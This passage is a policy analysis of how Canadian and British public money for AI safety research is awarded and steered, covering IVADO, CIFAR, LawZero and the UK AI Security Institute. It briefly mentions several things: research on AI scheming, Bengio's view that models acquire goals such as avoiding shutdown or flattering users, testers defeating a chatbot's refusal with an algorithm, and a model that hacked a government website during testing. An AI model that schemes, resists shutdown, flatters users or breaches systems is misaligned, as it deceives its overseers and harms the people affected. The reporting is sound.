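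A professor at one of the five universities must lead each team, though researchers elsewhere in Canada can join and receive money. At least 10% of the budget must support researchers early in their careers. Full proposals were due on 19 November 2026, and the guidelines from IVADO (2026) set out how judges will score them:

| Criterion | Weight | What judges look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 50% | An important and original problem, sound methods, several disciplines, attention to equity and diversity |
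| Outcomes and impacts | 30% | Benefits to society, including under-represented groups; involvement of likely users; training |
| Implementation, team and budget | 20% together | A workable plan, a capable and diverse team, justified costs, efforts to find other funding |
| Strategic positioning | Outside the weighting | Fit with R3AI, and collaborations, including with IVADO's established partners |

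Outside experts score the first three criteria. A joint committee of IVADO's scientific leaders and outside experts assesses the fourth, strategic positioning, and IVADO's leadership makes the final decision. Strategic positioning carries no percentage, so applicants cannot tell how much a good fit might make up for weaker science. Some of IVADO's leaders also do the research. Aaron Courville, who succeeded Bengio as IVADO's scientific director, co-led the first machine learning cluster and belongs to the safety cluster. Everyone eligible for funding must declare conflicts of interest. This rule and the outside scoring reduce the risk of favouritism but do not remove it.

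A team can apply without a company or other partner. Partners receive no money from the call, and each must write a letter describing its commitment. According to IVADO's *Our answers to your most frequently asked questions*, cash or in-kind support is optional but "may be viewed favorably", and a partner may have a say in a project's direction. Partners can also help a proposal under three headings in the table, through user involvement, extra funding and collaboration. They may be public bodies or community groups, so the rules do not force a safety team towards industry. Still, a team studying the failures of a company's product would find it harder to sign up that company than would a team helping to sell the product. IVADO's closeness to companies is already controversial in Montréal.

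The call's guidelines also "particularly encourage" proposals that match the federal priorities in AI for All, which the government had published only days before. Their list of these priorities begins with safe, trustworthy and responsible AI, and includes faster adoption of AI in industries such as health, energy and manufacturing. The call thus applies the government's 2026 priorities to a grant awarded in 2023, although applicants may ignore them and still qualify. The likely effect on the research agenda could favour safety research, adoption research or both.

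From 2027 to 2030, clusters may not hold internal calls for new projects, and each must define all its work at the outset. This rule could limit researchers' choices more than any of the preferences. Teams can report adjustments to their plans, but a safety group that discovers a new problem in 2028 will have less room to pursue it than a professor with a CIFAR chair. IVADO also releases the second and third years' money only after approving a progress report and confirming that the team has spent at least 70% of the previous year's budget. Researchers have more freedom over publication, since the guidelines require them to follow the federal open-access policy and acknowledge the funders, but not to show IVADO a paper before it appears.

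### What safety receives and studies

IVADO plans to announce its decisions on 5 February 2027, so the safety theme's share is still unknown. If IVADO splits the C$20 million evenly over the ten themes, safety would receive C$2 million, or 1.6% of the whole federal grant. Over three years, that is about C$667,000 a year. IVADO suggests spending 78% of a cluster's budget on salaries and professional services, which would be C$520,000 a year. At an illustrative C$40,000 per student, that would pay for 13 students.

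Safety's actual share could differ considerably from the C$2 million estimate. A single cluster can receive at most C$1.95 million, slightly less than the even share. If IVADO funds three new themes and divides the money thirteen ways, safety would receive about C$1.5 million. Two safety clusters at the maximum would receive C$3.9 million in total. The published awards should replace the estimate once they appear.

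IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes the existing cluster's work on three subjects. The first is finding harmful biases in language models and weaknesses that attackers could exploit in AI agents that use the web. The second is interpretability, which includes testing whether a model's explanation of its answer matches how it reached that answer. The third is how AI agents interact with each other and how to steer them towards cooperation. Of the 12 projects listed, David Krueger's most directly concerns the fear of losing control of AI. He is replicating research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people supervising it.

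IVADO also funds related work under other labels. Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal, a member of the safety cluster, holds a separate chair in quality assurance for machine learning software, funded by IVADO and Québec's research agency. One of the chair's projects found flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant, and another built design tools for the aircraft maker Bombardier. The C$2 million would not include any of this work.

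The safety cluster's researchers also expect to play a key role in advising the government on AI safety and future regulation. A ministry that disliked their advice could not directly cut off the cluster's funding, because the federal rules on suspending or ending payments apply to the university's whole grant.

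## Canadian money given directly for safety research

Federal grants to Mila and IVADO pay for AI research in general, including safety. The federal government also funds safety research specifically. Through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, it gives small grants to many university teams and pays for projects of its own choosing. In September 2026 it joined Germany in promising up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal.

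### Who sets the questions at the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute began with C$50 million over five years. It is an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), and other organisations do its research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). CIFAR runs a stream led by researchers, and the National Research Council, a federal agency with its own laboratories, runs a stream directed by the government.

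| | CIFAR stream | National Research Council stream |
|---|---|---|
| Money | C$27m, from November 2024 to March 2029 | Part of the other C$23m, which presumably also pays for the office |
| Legal form | Contribution agreement with a charity | Memorandum of understanding with a federal agency |
| Who sets the questions | Researchers, within themes that CIFAR chooses | The government |
| Subjects | Any critical question about AI safety | Government priorities such as cybersecurity, and joint work with other countries' institutes |

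ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, describes the legal forms of the two streams, which affect how easily the government can redirect the research. If ministers stopped worrying about people losing control of AI and wanted work on online fraud instead, they could reassign the National Research Council's staff within months, because the council is part of the government. At CIFAR they would have to renegotiate a signed agreement or wait for it to end in 2029. The council's president, Mitch Davies, openly tied its stream to the government's aims, describing its subject as AI systems "crucial to government priorities and Canada's innovation objectives".

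CIFAR's agreement is also looser than the one that governs Mila's work with industry. ISED's public record of the agreement lists five expected results: scientific knowledge and skills, collaboration between institutions, information for policy makers, trained specialists, and transfer of knowledge. None is tied to a particular subject or requires a set number of business partners. Oddly, the same record describes the wider programme's purpose as supporting innovation, including commercialisation and adoption, and does not mention safety. This is probably standard departmental wording, but it would help an official who wanted to push CIFAR towards commercial work.

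It is less clear how much say ISED's own office has. At the launch, the government made the office responsible for overseeing the research agenda. In the minister's briefing note two weeks later, the department described the office's job as policy coordination and international engagement. Overseeing the agenda could give civil servants some influence over CIFAR's themes. In *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR calls its programme the institute's "independent scientific research engine". CIFAR has an interest in calling the programme independent, but it did put two professors in charge, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto.

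### What CIFAR has paid for

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects in four rounds.

| Announced | Projects | Money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 catalyst projects | C$100,000 each for one year | Misinformation, language models, safety of AI in use |
| November 2025 | 2 networks | About C$1.4m together, by subtraction | Fake evidence in the courts; inequality between languages |
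| February 2026 | 4 projects in the Alignment Project | C$165,000 each for one year | Alignment |
| March 2026 | 8 catalyst projects | Just over C$1m together | Social sciences and humanities |

The figure for the networks is an estimate. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. If those were the ten catalyst projects and the two networks, the networks received the C$1.4 million left after the catalyst projects' C$1 million.

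CIFAR has been slow to spend the money. In the first third of the agreement's term, it announced four rounds of awards worth roughly C$4.4 million, or 16% of the C$27 million total. Spending at an even pace would use about C$6 million a year, more than twice what CIFAR awarded in 2025. Some of the total must also pay for staff, training and events, so less than the remaining 84% is unspent. The slow start leaves CIFAR with money for subjects that nobody foresaw in 2024.

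Across the four rounds, CIFAR seems to pick a broad theme and let researchers propose the questions. Its announcements omit reviewers' names, scoring criteria and the number of rejected proposals, so an outsider learns much less about this selection than about IVADO's, which has published scoring weights. The list of winners gives some idea of how CIFAR's selection works. All ten catalyst projects of June 2025 included at least one holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and half included a member of Mila (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Three of the four alignment projects also went to chairs, but only two of the eight social science teams had one.

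The overlap may simply mean that CIFAR had already given chairs to most of the Canadians qualified for this work. The overlap has a mixed effect on independence. A professor with five years of chair funding can afford to lose a C$100,000 grant, and so has little reason to please whoever awards it. The postdoctoral researchers the grant supports, up to two per project, lack that security because their money ends after a year. The overlap also makes it harder for someone outside the established network to get a first grant.

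Bengio was one of the ten. CIFAR announced his grant the day after he launched LawZero, whose work is on a similar subject. The grant pays him to work out the hidden reasons behind a language model's answers, with the eventual aim of building a monitor that makes AI agents safer to use. He had endorsed the institute when the minister launched it at Mila's offices in November 2024 (Mila, 2024). The grant is small, at C$100,000, and Bengio is an obvious candidate for any Canadian safety programme, but the same small group of people advises on safety policy, praises it and receives money from it.

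### What the spread of topics shows

CIFAR's definition of safety runs from algorithmic bias and deepfakes to the loss of human control over AI, and the projects cover most of that range. Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing safeguards for automated chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aeroplane's black box. Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia is trying to stop image generators from producing explicit pictures or reproducing private data from their training. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, also at Toronto, are repeatedly surveying voters to see whether several conversations with the same chatbot change political attitudes more than one does. Another team is using the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources and the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace to design Indigenous oversight of AI.

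The four projects in the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, are the most concentrated group on alignment. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, gives their subjects:

- Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together.
- Linglong Kong is testing whether corrective training can be trusted to fix a model that starts to misbehave after release, or whether it needs deeper safeguards.
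- Bei Jiang is estimating failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never catch a failure.
- Yonatan Kahn is using simulated data from particle physics, where the right answer is known, to study how AI systems learn.

Canada pays these researchers, while the British institute leads the fund and its partners supply computing and expert help. The C$1 million that CIFAR committed would cover all four projects for one year and about half the cost of a second year, which the terms allow but do not guarantee. Because Canada shares this research agenda with Britain, it is harder for ministers in either country to redirect the work alone. The Government of Canada (2025) still presented the investment to Canadians as a way to "ensure economic growth".

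Five of the 22 catalyst and alignment projects concern misinformation or political persuasion, and the network on fake evidence is loosely related. When ministers launched the institute, they listed disinformation and election interference among the main risks, and that month Canada co-led international talks on AI-generated content in San Francisco. This could be an agenda effect, but researchers also had their own reasons to study misinformation. Telling the two explanations apart would require the rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish.

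As CIFAR describes them, none of the 22 projects is about whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly, although rapid adoption is central to federal policy. A project on the economics of AI certification, led by Jesse Perla of the University of British Columbia, could produce research the government needs. In June 2026, just over two months after CIFAR announced the project, the government promised a certification programme for trustworthy AI products. Perla's team may well have chosen the subject without that plan in mind, and certification can hold companies back as well as help them sell. Still, a ministry seems more likely to use this project than one that recommended delay.

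### The further C$50 million

AI for All, the national strategy of June 2026, doubles the institute's announced funding to C$100 million. In it, ISED asks the institute to track new risks, advance technical research and carry out transparent evaluations of AI models. The strategy does not specify what period the money covers or how it will be divided between CIFAR and the National Research Council.

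Evaluation was already part of the plan. The minister's 2024 note listed risk assessment and evaluation frameworks among the institute's subjects, and CIFAR's 2025 review highlighted a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models. The strategy makes evaluation a main task, which could change who sets the research questions. Evaluating models for the public is closer to a government service than to a professor's research project, and it has to keep pace with companies' new releases. If most of the new money goes to this work, officials will choose a larger share of what the institute does.

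Evaluation also gives the institute more chances to embarrass its own department. ISED wants the share of Canadian businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034 and regards trust as the way to get there. Its strategy cites a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. A harsh report on a popular model might lower that trust for a while. But people have little reason to believe an evaluator that never publishes bad news, so a government that wants lasting trust should want honest results too. The word "transparent" is encouraging, but the strategy does not say whether the institute may publish findings that a minister or a company would rather keep private.

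### How LawZero grew from donors to governments

LawZero opened in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. It is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a model trained to estimate whether statements are true. Current chatbots first learn to predict what a person would write and then learn to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio argues that both steps leave a model with goals nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown or flattering the user. LawZero would use mostly the same text as other developers, but label it either as something a person said or as an established fact, such as a mathematical proof or a measurement. If many web pages claim that the Earth is flat, the model should infer that many people hold a false belief. An operator could run the model alongside an ordinary AI agent to estimate how likely each of the agent's actions is to cause harm, and block the dangerous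 ones.

This account comes from Bengio's April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the method would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are moving fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio replies that it would be foolish to back only one approach when the stakes are so high.

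LawZero's first money came from donors. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) reports that Bengio had raised about US$30 million and expected it to last about 18 months, or until the end of 2026. LawZero (2025) named among its donors Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Gates Foundation had joined them by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By April the donations came to about US$35 million, and Bengio hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. In July, NVIDIA donated computing to train and test parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026), but LawZero did not put a value on the gift.

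On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) also reports that LawZero planned to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it wanted. The commitment of up to C$300 million followed on 16 September, about three months before the first donations were due to run out.

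With that sum, the two governments would supply about six-sevenths of LawZero's funding, excluding gifts of computing, since the US$35 million from donors is worth about C$49 million at roughly C$1.40 to the US dollar. The sum is also three times the total announced for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so even if Canada paid only half, it would be putting more into one laboratory's method than into the whole institute. The announcements describe negotiations between ministers and LawZero, with no open competition in which rival approaches could have bid.

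### What the C$300 million is for

LawZero (2026) plans to use the money to hire more researchers, obtain computing power and open an office in Berlin. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide dedicated computing power in Canada. The money would not pay for a model as large as the leading companies' models, which Bengio thinks would cost billions.

Little is public about the conditions. LawZero's announcement gives no split between the two countries, no payment schedule and no terms on publishing or ownership of the results. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but the announcement's wording is "up to", which usually means that some of the money depends on later decisions or results. The Berlin office and the Canadian computing may also be conditions, since each puts part of the project in one of the funding countries, although LawZero presents them as its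 own plans.

Ministers justified the spending mainly on grounds of sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build and run important technology without relying on foreign companies or governments. Solomon said the investment would help ensure the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of good jobs and of helping Canadian industries compete. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, explained the technical idea in some detail and said it strengthened both countries' technological sovereignty. All three also mentioned safety or responsible development.

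LawZero's own language has moved in the same direction. At its launch it called itself a non-profit organisation and said AI should be developed as a "global public good". In the September announcement it is called a "not-for-profit startup", and it refers to an "urgent need for sovereign leadership in next-generation AI systems". The change suggests that LawZero has learned which arguments win public money. However, a joint announcement with two governments naturally echoes their themes, and a press release is poor evidence of what researchers work on.

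### Is LawZero insulated from pressure?

LawZero said at its launch that it had chosen a non-profit structure to ensure it was "insulated from market and government pressures", which it thought could compromise AI safety. The structure does protect it from one kind of market pressure, because it has no shareholders who could sue or replace its directors for not selling a dangerous but profitable product.

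Market demand has helped to shape LawZero's research even without investors. LawZero first presented Scientist AI as a system that would not act in the world at all. By April 2026 Bengio was extending the design to agents, which he told Wiblin are "what the world is demanding and building". This may be the right choice for safety, because a safe system that nobody wants will not replace an unsafe one, and Bengio believes that his months of mathematical work carry the safety guarantees over to agents. LawZero also accepts computing power from NVIDIA, which sells the chips behind most of the AI systems Bengio warns about.

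LawZero's non-profit status protects it much less from government influence, because it doesn't affect where the money comes from. LawZero will depend on the two governments for most of its budget, so it will have renewal in mind, like any institute that relies on core funding. Having two government funders gives it the same limited protection that Mila gets from being funded by both Ottawa and Québec.

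LawZero's strongest protection is probably its board, which shares with an advisory council the task of keeping the organisation to its mission (LawZero, 2026). The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and the members named in January 2026 include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. None of them is a serving minister or official, and their reputations do not depend on LawZero. The board does have a link to public money, because one member, Valérie Pisano, runs Mila, whose largest public funder is the Canadian government. Fundraising was also among the board and council's priorities for 2026, so the same people must protect the mission and raise money.

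LawZero does not mention insulation in its September announcement. It seems to consider government money compatible with independence, because Bengio told Axios at the launch that governments could become backers. On that reading, the promise was always about control and never ruled out public funding. The closest thing to an argument for this position is Bengio's view of who should control advanced AI. He told Axios that no single person or company should, "or even one government", and he told Wiblin that a diverse group of countries would be safer. Funding from Canada and Germany together fits this view better than funding from Canada alone. But Bengio also warned Wiblin against leaving control with "one or two governments", and LawZero has two government funders. His argument is also about who controls powerful AI, so it has little bearing on whether a funder can sway the laboratory that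 builds it.

The clearest conflict between LawZero and its largest funders may come if the research succeeds. LawZero's stated mission is to make safe AI available as a global public good, while the funders want technology that gives their own countries an advantage. For now, both aims require the same work. If Scientist AI proves useful, LawZero will have to decide whether companies in the United States or China can use it on the same terms as Canadian and German ones. Neither LawZero nor the ministers said in September whether the governments would have a say in that decision.

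## Britain's state institute and its grants

Canada's government mostly pays other organisations to do safety research, while Britain's also employs its own researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI says it tests leading AI models before companies release them, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and advances research into solutions, partly through grants. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers gave it a stronger focus on security.

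### A laboratory inside a department

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm. Such tests depend on the cooperation of companies, which give the institute access to unreleased models by agreement. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience makes them better testers, but it also means some of them examine the work of former colleagues.

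The institute's money comes from a plan to expand the use of AI. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave DSIT £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan also funds a twentyfold expansion of public computing for research and a unit, with up to £500 million, to build up Britain's own AI industry. The institute therefore receives 12% of a budget that is mostly for growth. Canada's safety institute is similarly one chapter of AI for All.

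DSIT planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. After that 9% cut, inflation would have further reduced what the money could buy each year until 2030.

### The October 2026 package

The government changed course on 24 October 2026, when it announced about £600 million of new spending on AI, mostly to defend against threats to health and security. The table groups the items listed in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, which total £621 million.

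| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cyber defences for critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £130m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| Investment in British AI companies, and research and procurement contracts | £120m |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m |
| Countermeasures against pathogens | £65m |
| Regional projects, a chip design academy and a prize | £63m |
| Research on the economic impact of AI | £23m |

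Press accounts did not specify the period over which the institute will receive its extra £120 million. If it covers the same four years as the £240 million, the institute will have £90 million a year, 50% more than DSIT had planned. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website.

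As part of the package, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's own £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's own account, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, along with model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will also work with the lab, but the government did not put a value on their help.

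The £200 million overstates what the companies are giving up, because they presumably value the credits at customer prices, which are normally higher than the cost of running the models. Even at full price, Anthropic's share would be about 1% of the $12 billion or more that CNA says it spent on operations last year. The lab cannot spend the credits on salaries, laboratory equipment, or another company's models. Scientists who build their methods around two companies' models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

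The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments. That fits the lab better than it fits AISI, which ministers can redirect from within DSIT. Being outside a department gives the lab some independence from ministers, but not from the companies that supply it. Dependence on those companies matters less for the lab than it would for AISI, because the lab's main job is to use their models, not to judge them. But the government also wants the lab to study biological risks that AI makes worse, and some of those could come from its donors' products. Much of the lab's independence will depend on its scientific advisory committee, which will draw on academia, industry and charities. The government has yet to publish the committee's details.

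People also move between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

### The institute's first grants

AISI started giving grants in the autumn of 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants funded research on protecting society from the effects of AI, rather than on making the models safer. The scope was deliberately broad and included the economy, schools, the media, courts and health care. Applicants could ask for up to £200,000 to study weaknesses that advanced AI might expose over the next two to five years.

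The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) describes the grant programme's selection process. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the peer review. All first-round assessors came from outside the institute and the research councils, and the organisers kept the option of choosing part of the shortlist at random. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, and the institute made the final choice. Random selection can help a funder find people it does not already know, which was one of the programme's aims.

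The AI Security Institute chose 20 projects, which it announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Together they would cost £4 million if each received the maximum grant. The institute had planned a second phase with larger grants for the most promising directions, but by about mid-2025 its grants page listed the scheme as closed and did not mention another phase.

By then the institute had opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on four problems in AI security, including criminal misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Proposals had to offer research that would not otherwise happen, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, so an agenda effect was a condition of funding. The first scheme had focused on society's weaknesses, while the new fund focused on the security of AI systems. This narrower focus came only a few weeks after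 the institute changed its name, although the fund still accepted other innovative proposals on safety.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By that count, a single British call was larger than a year's grants for the same kind of work from the field's biggest charitable donor, which was also Transformer's main funder.

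The published priorities cover how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to build systems that do not try. Seven advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. They are Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research.

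Applicants from any country could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million. Selection had several steps:

1. Each team submitted a short outline by 10 September 2025. It contained a problem statement and a list of deliverables, each of up to 500 words, and a brief budget.
2. Research sponsors, who are experts at the institute, judged whether the project was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. An outline had to pass on all five counts.
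3. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on its aims, methods and budget.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the funding decisions.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one application in eight passed the first stage, and nearly 60% of those were funded. Most applications were therefore rejected at the outline stage, for which the original timetable allowed about a week. With more than 800 outlines to read, the sponsors would have had little time for unusual or badly explained proposals.

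The sponsors' help also gives the institute more influence over the research than CIFAR has in Canada, where researchers propose projects within a broad theme. A British sponsor can suggest a narrower question or a different method before the panel sees the proposal. This probably improves many projects, and keeping sponsors off the panel stops them from voting for teams they have helped. But a team that has already beaten one-in-eight odds and now has a better-than-even chance of funding is unlikely to reject its sponsor's advice.

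The funded projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how the rules around an AI system and what it remembers affect its behaviour. Two physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The 60 projects would average about £450,000 each if they received all of the £27 million.

### Who pays, and who chooses

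The money grew from £15 million to £27 million while the institute was selecting projects. Sixteen organisations, including the institute, now support the fund.

| | Backers at the launch, July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and bodies that distribute public money | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
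| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the fund's £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. That would pay for 12 projects at the average grant size. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits when the fund opened, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the total includes those credits at full value, the two companies supplied almost two-fifths of it. The government's announcements include no figure for Anthropic or Microsoft.

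OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of approved projects the fund can afford. The dates support this, since reviewers had probably finished ranking the proposals by the time the money was available. Full proposals were due in October 2025 and decisions in November, while OpenAI announced its gift in February 2026, when the institute also announced the awards.

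The fund's rules are looser than OpenAI's statement suggests. Under the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. OpenAI can speak only for itself, and Anthropic and Amazon were members before the first application arrived. The institute did not disclose in its award announcement whether any funder had used these rights. Some money does follow the donor's interests, since Canada paid for four projects led by researchers in Canada. The rules could therefore give a company a role in choosing projects, but there is no public evidence that one has used it.

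### LawZero and its founder's seat

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, is one of the 60 grantees, and its project was the first of three examples the institute presented. The grant supports two parts of Scientist AI. One tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. The other has a component that proposes hypotheses and a component that checks them, and the two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

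Bengio was one of the fund's advisers from its launch, about two months after LawZero opened. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* still listed him as an adviser. It gave his posts as professor at the Université de Montréal and founder and scientific adviser of Mila, but omitted LawZero. The institute's announcement named him as LawZero's founder but left out his advisory role, so neither document alone shows the connection.

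Neither announcement shows whether Bengio stepped aside when LawZero applied. The only published safeguard is general. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the organisers considered conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. The rules do not name advisers as reviewers or decision-makers, so Bengio may have had no part in the award. He could still have influenced the fund's priorities before LawZero applied.

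There are good reasons to fund LawZero anyway. Alignment research is a small field, and a fund that excluded its advisers' organisations would lose either good advisers or good projects. The grant is also unlikely to matter much to LawZero, since the usual maximum is £1 million and Canada and Germany later offered C$300 million. The institute could settle the question by publishing who took part in the decision.

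### What grantees sign

Applicants cannot normally negotiate the standard contract that DSIT uses for projects it funds directly. Officials review each project monthly and pay after the team has reported on its milestones. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. The institute recommends that projects it funds itself last four to six months, whereas a Canada CIFAR AI Chair lasts five years. The recommended length across the whole fund is 6 to 24 months because other members of the coalition can pay for longer work, so a team that needs two years is better off with one of them.

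The contract also lets DSIT suspend payments or demand money back if any director or employee of the organisation receiving the grant "brings the Authority [DSIT] into disrepute". At a university, that could cover thousands of people who have nothing to do with the project. The clause was probably written with fraud and scandal in mind, and DSIT must normally give the recipient a chance to correct a fixable problem. But the clause does not exempt criticism of government policy, so a cautious university lawyer might advise a grantee to keep quiet.

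Publication is less certain under the Alignment Project than under the institute's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The first scheme required researchers to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release software under an open-source licence. In the Alignment Project, funders decide any limits on publication case by case, and the institute advises applicants to check in advance. DSIT's contract defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything the two sides develop during the project.

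Companies that apply may receive investment in return for shares. This adds another reason for secrecy, because an investor may want to keep private a method that a university would publish. Some secrecy is also justified for safety, because a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. The limits on publication would be easier to judge if the institute published how often it had imposed them and why.

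### The missing second round

When the government announced the awards, it promised that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute told applicants the same in *Our priority research areas*. The institute later wrote on the home page of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason in the notice. One possible cause is the planned cut in its budget from April 2026, though the fund relied heavily on outside money. Another is workload, since monthly calls and reviews for 60 projects would take up a good deal of its roughly 100 technical staff's time. The institute may also have wanted to see results first, as many projects had been running for only a few months. No public evidence favours any of these explanations over the others.

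Whatever the cause, the change hurt researchers who had planned around the promise. The fund deliberately recruited people new to alignment, and a mathematician who moves into the field for a year has good reason to return to a subject with steadier funding if money for the next year is in doubt. The £120 million announced in October could pay for a new round, but press accounts of the package did not mention one.

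### ARIA and provable safety

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency for high-risk, high-reward science, is one of the fund's backers and also runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said at the Alignment Project's launch that the agency was especially interested in mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI, which would complement Safeguarded AI. Testing can show that a system behaved safely in the cases tried, while a mathematical proof would cover every case that fits its assumptions, though it is difficult to make those assumptions match the real world.

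ARIA started with £800 million over five years, and the 2025 Spending Review raised its budget to £1 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. These totals cover all of ARIA's work, so they are only an upper limit on what Safeguarded AI could receive.

ARIA and the Alignment Project's advisers share an interest in proofs. On the project's website, Goldwasser and Lincoln both describe approaches that seek provable guarantees as fundamental. A British researcher who wants to prove things about AI therefore has two public programmes with sympathetic experts, although both get much of their money from the same government.

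### Should companies under test also pay?

Company money has made the Alignment Project considerably larger. Without OpenAI, the fund would have had about £21 million and perhaps 48 projects. Amazon's credits let academics run experiments that few universities could afford. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models, and that outsiders should explore theory and new ideas. Its gift mainly supports theoretical work by outsiders and does little to give them access to its models, although the fund offers grantees some credits for using commercial models.

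In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the fund but warned against depending on foreign technology companies that could gain undue influence over how Britain governs its data. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so he has a commercial reason to give this warning. His objection applies better to Amazon's computing credits than to cash grants to mathematicians.

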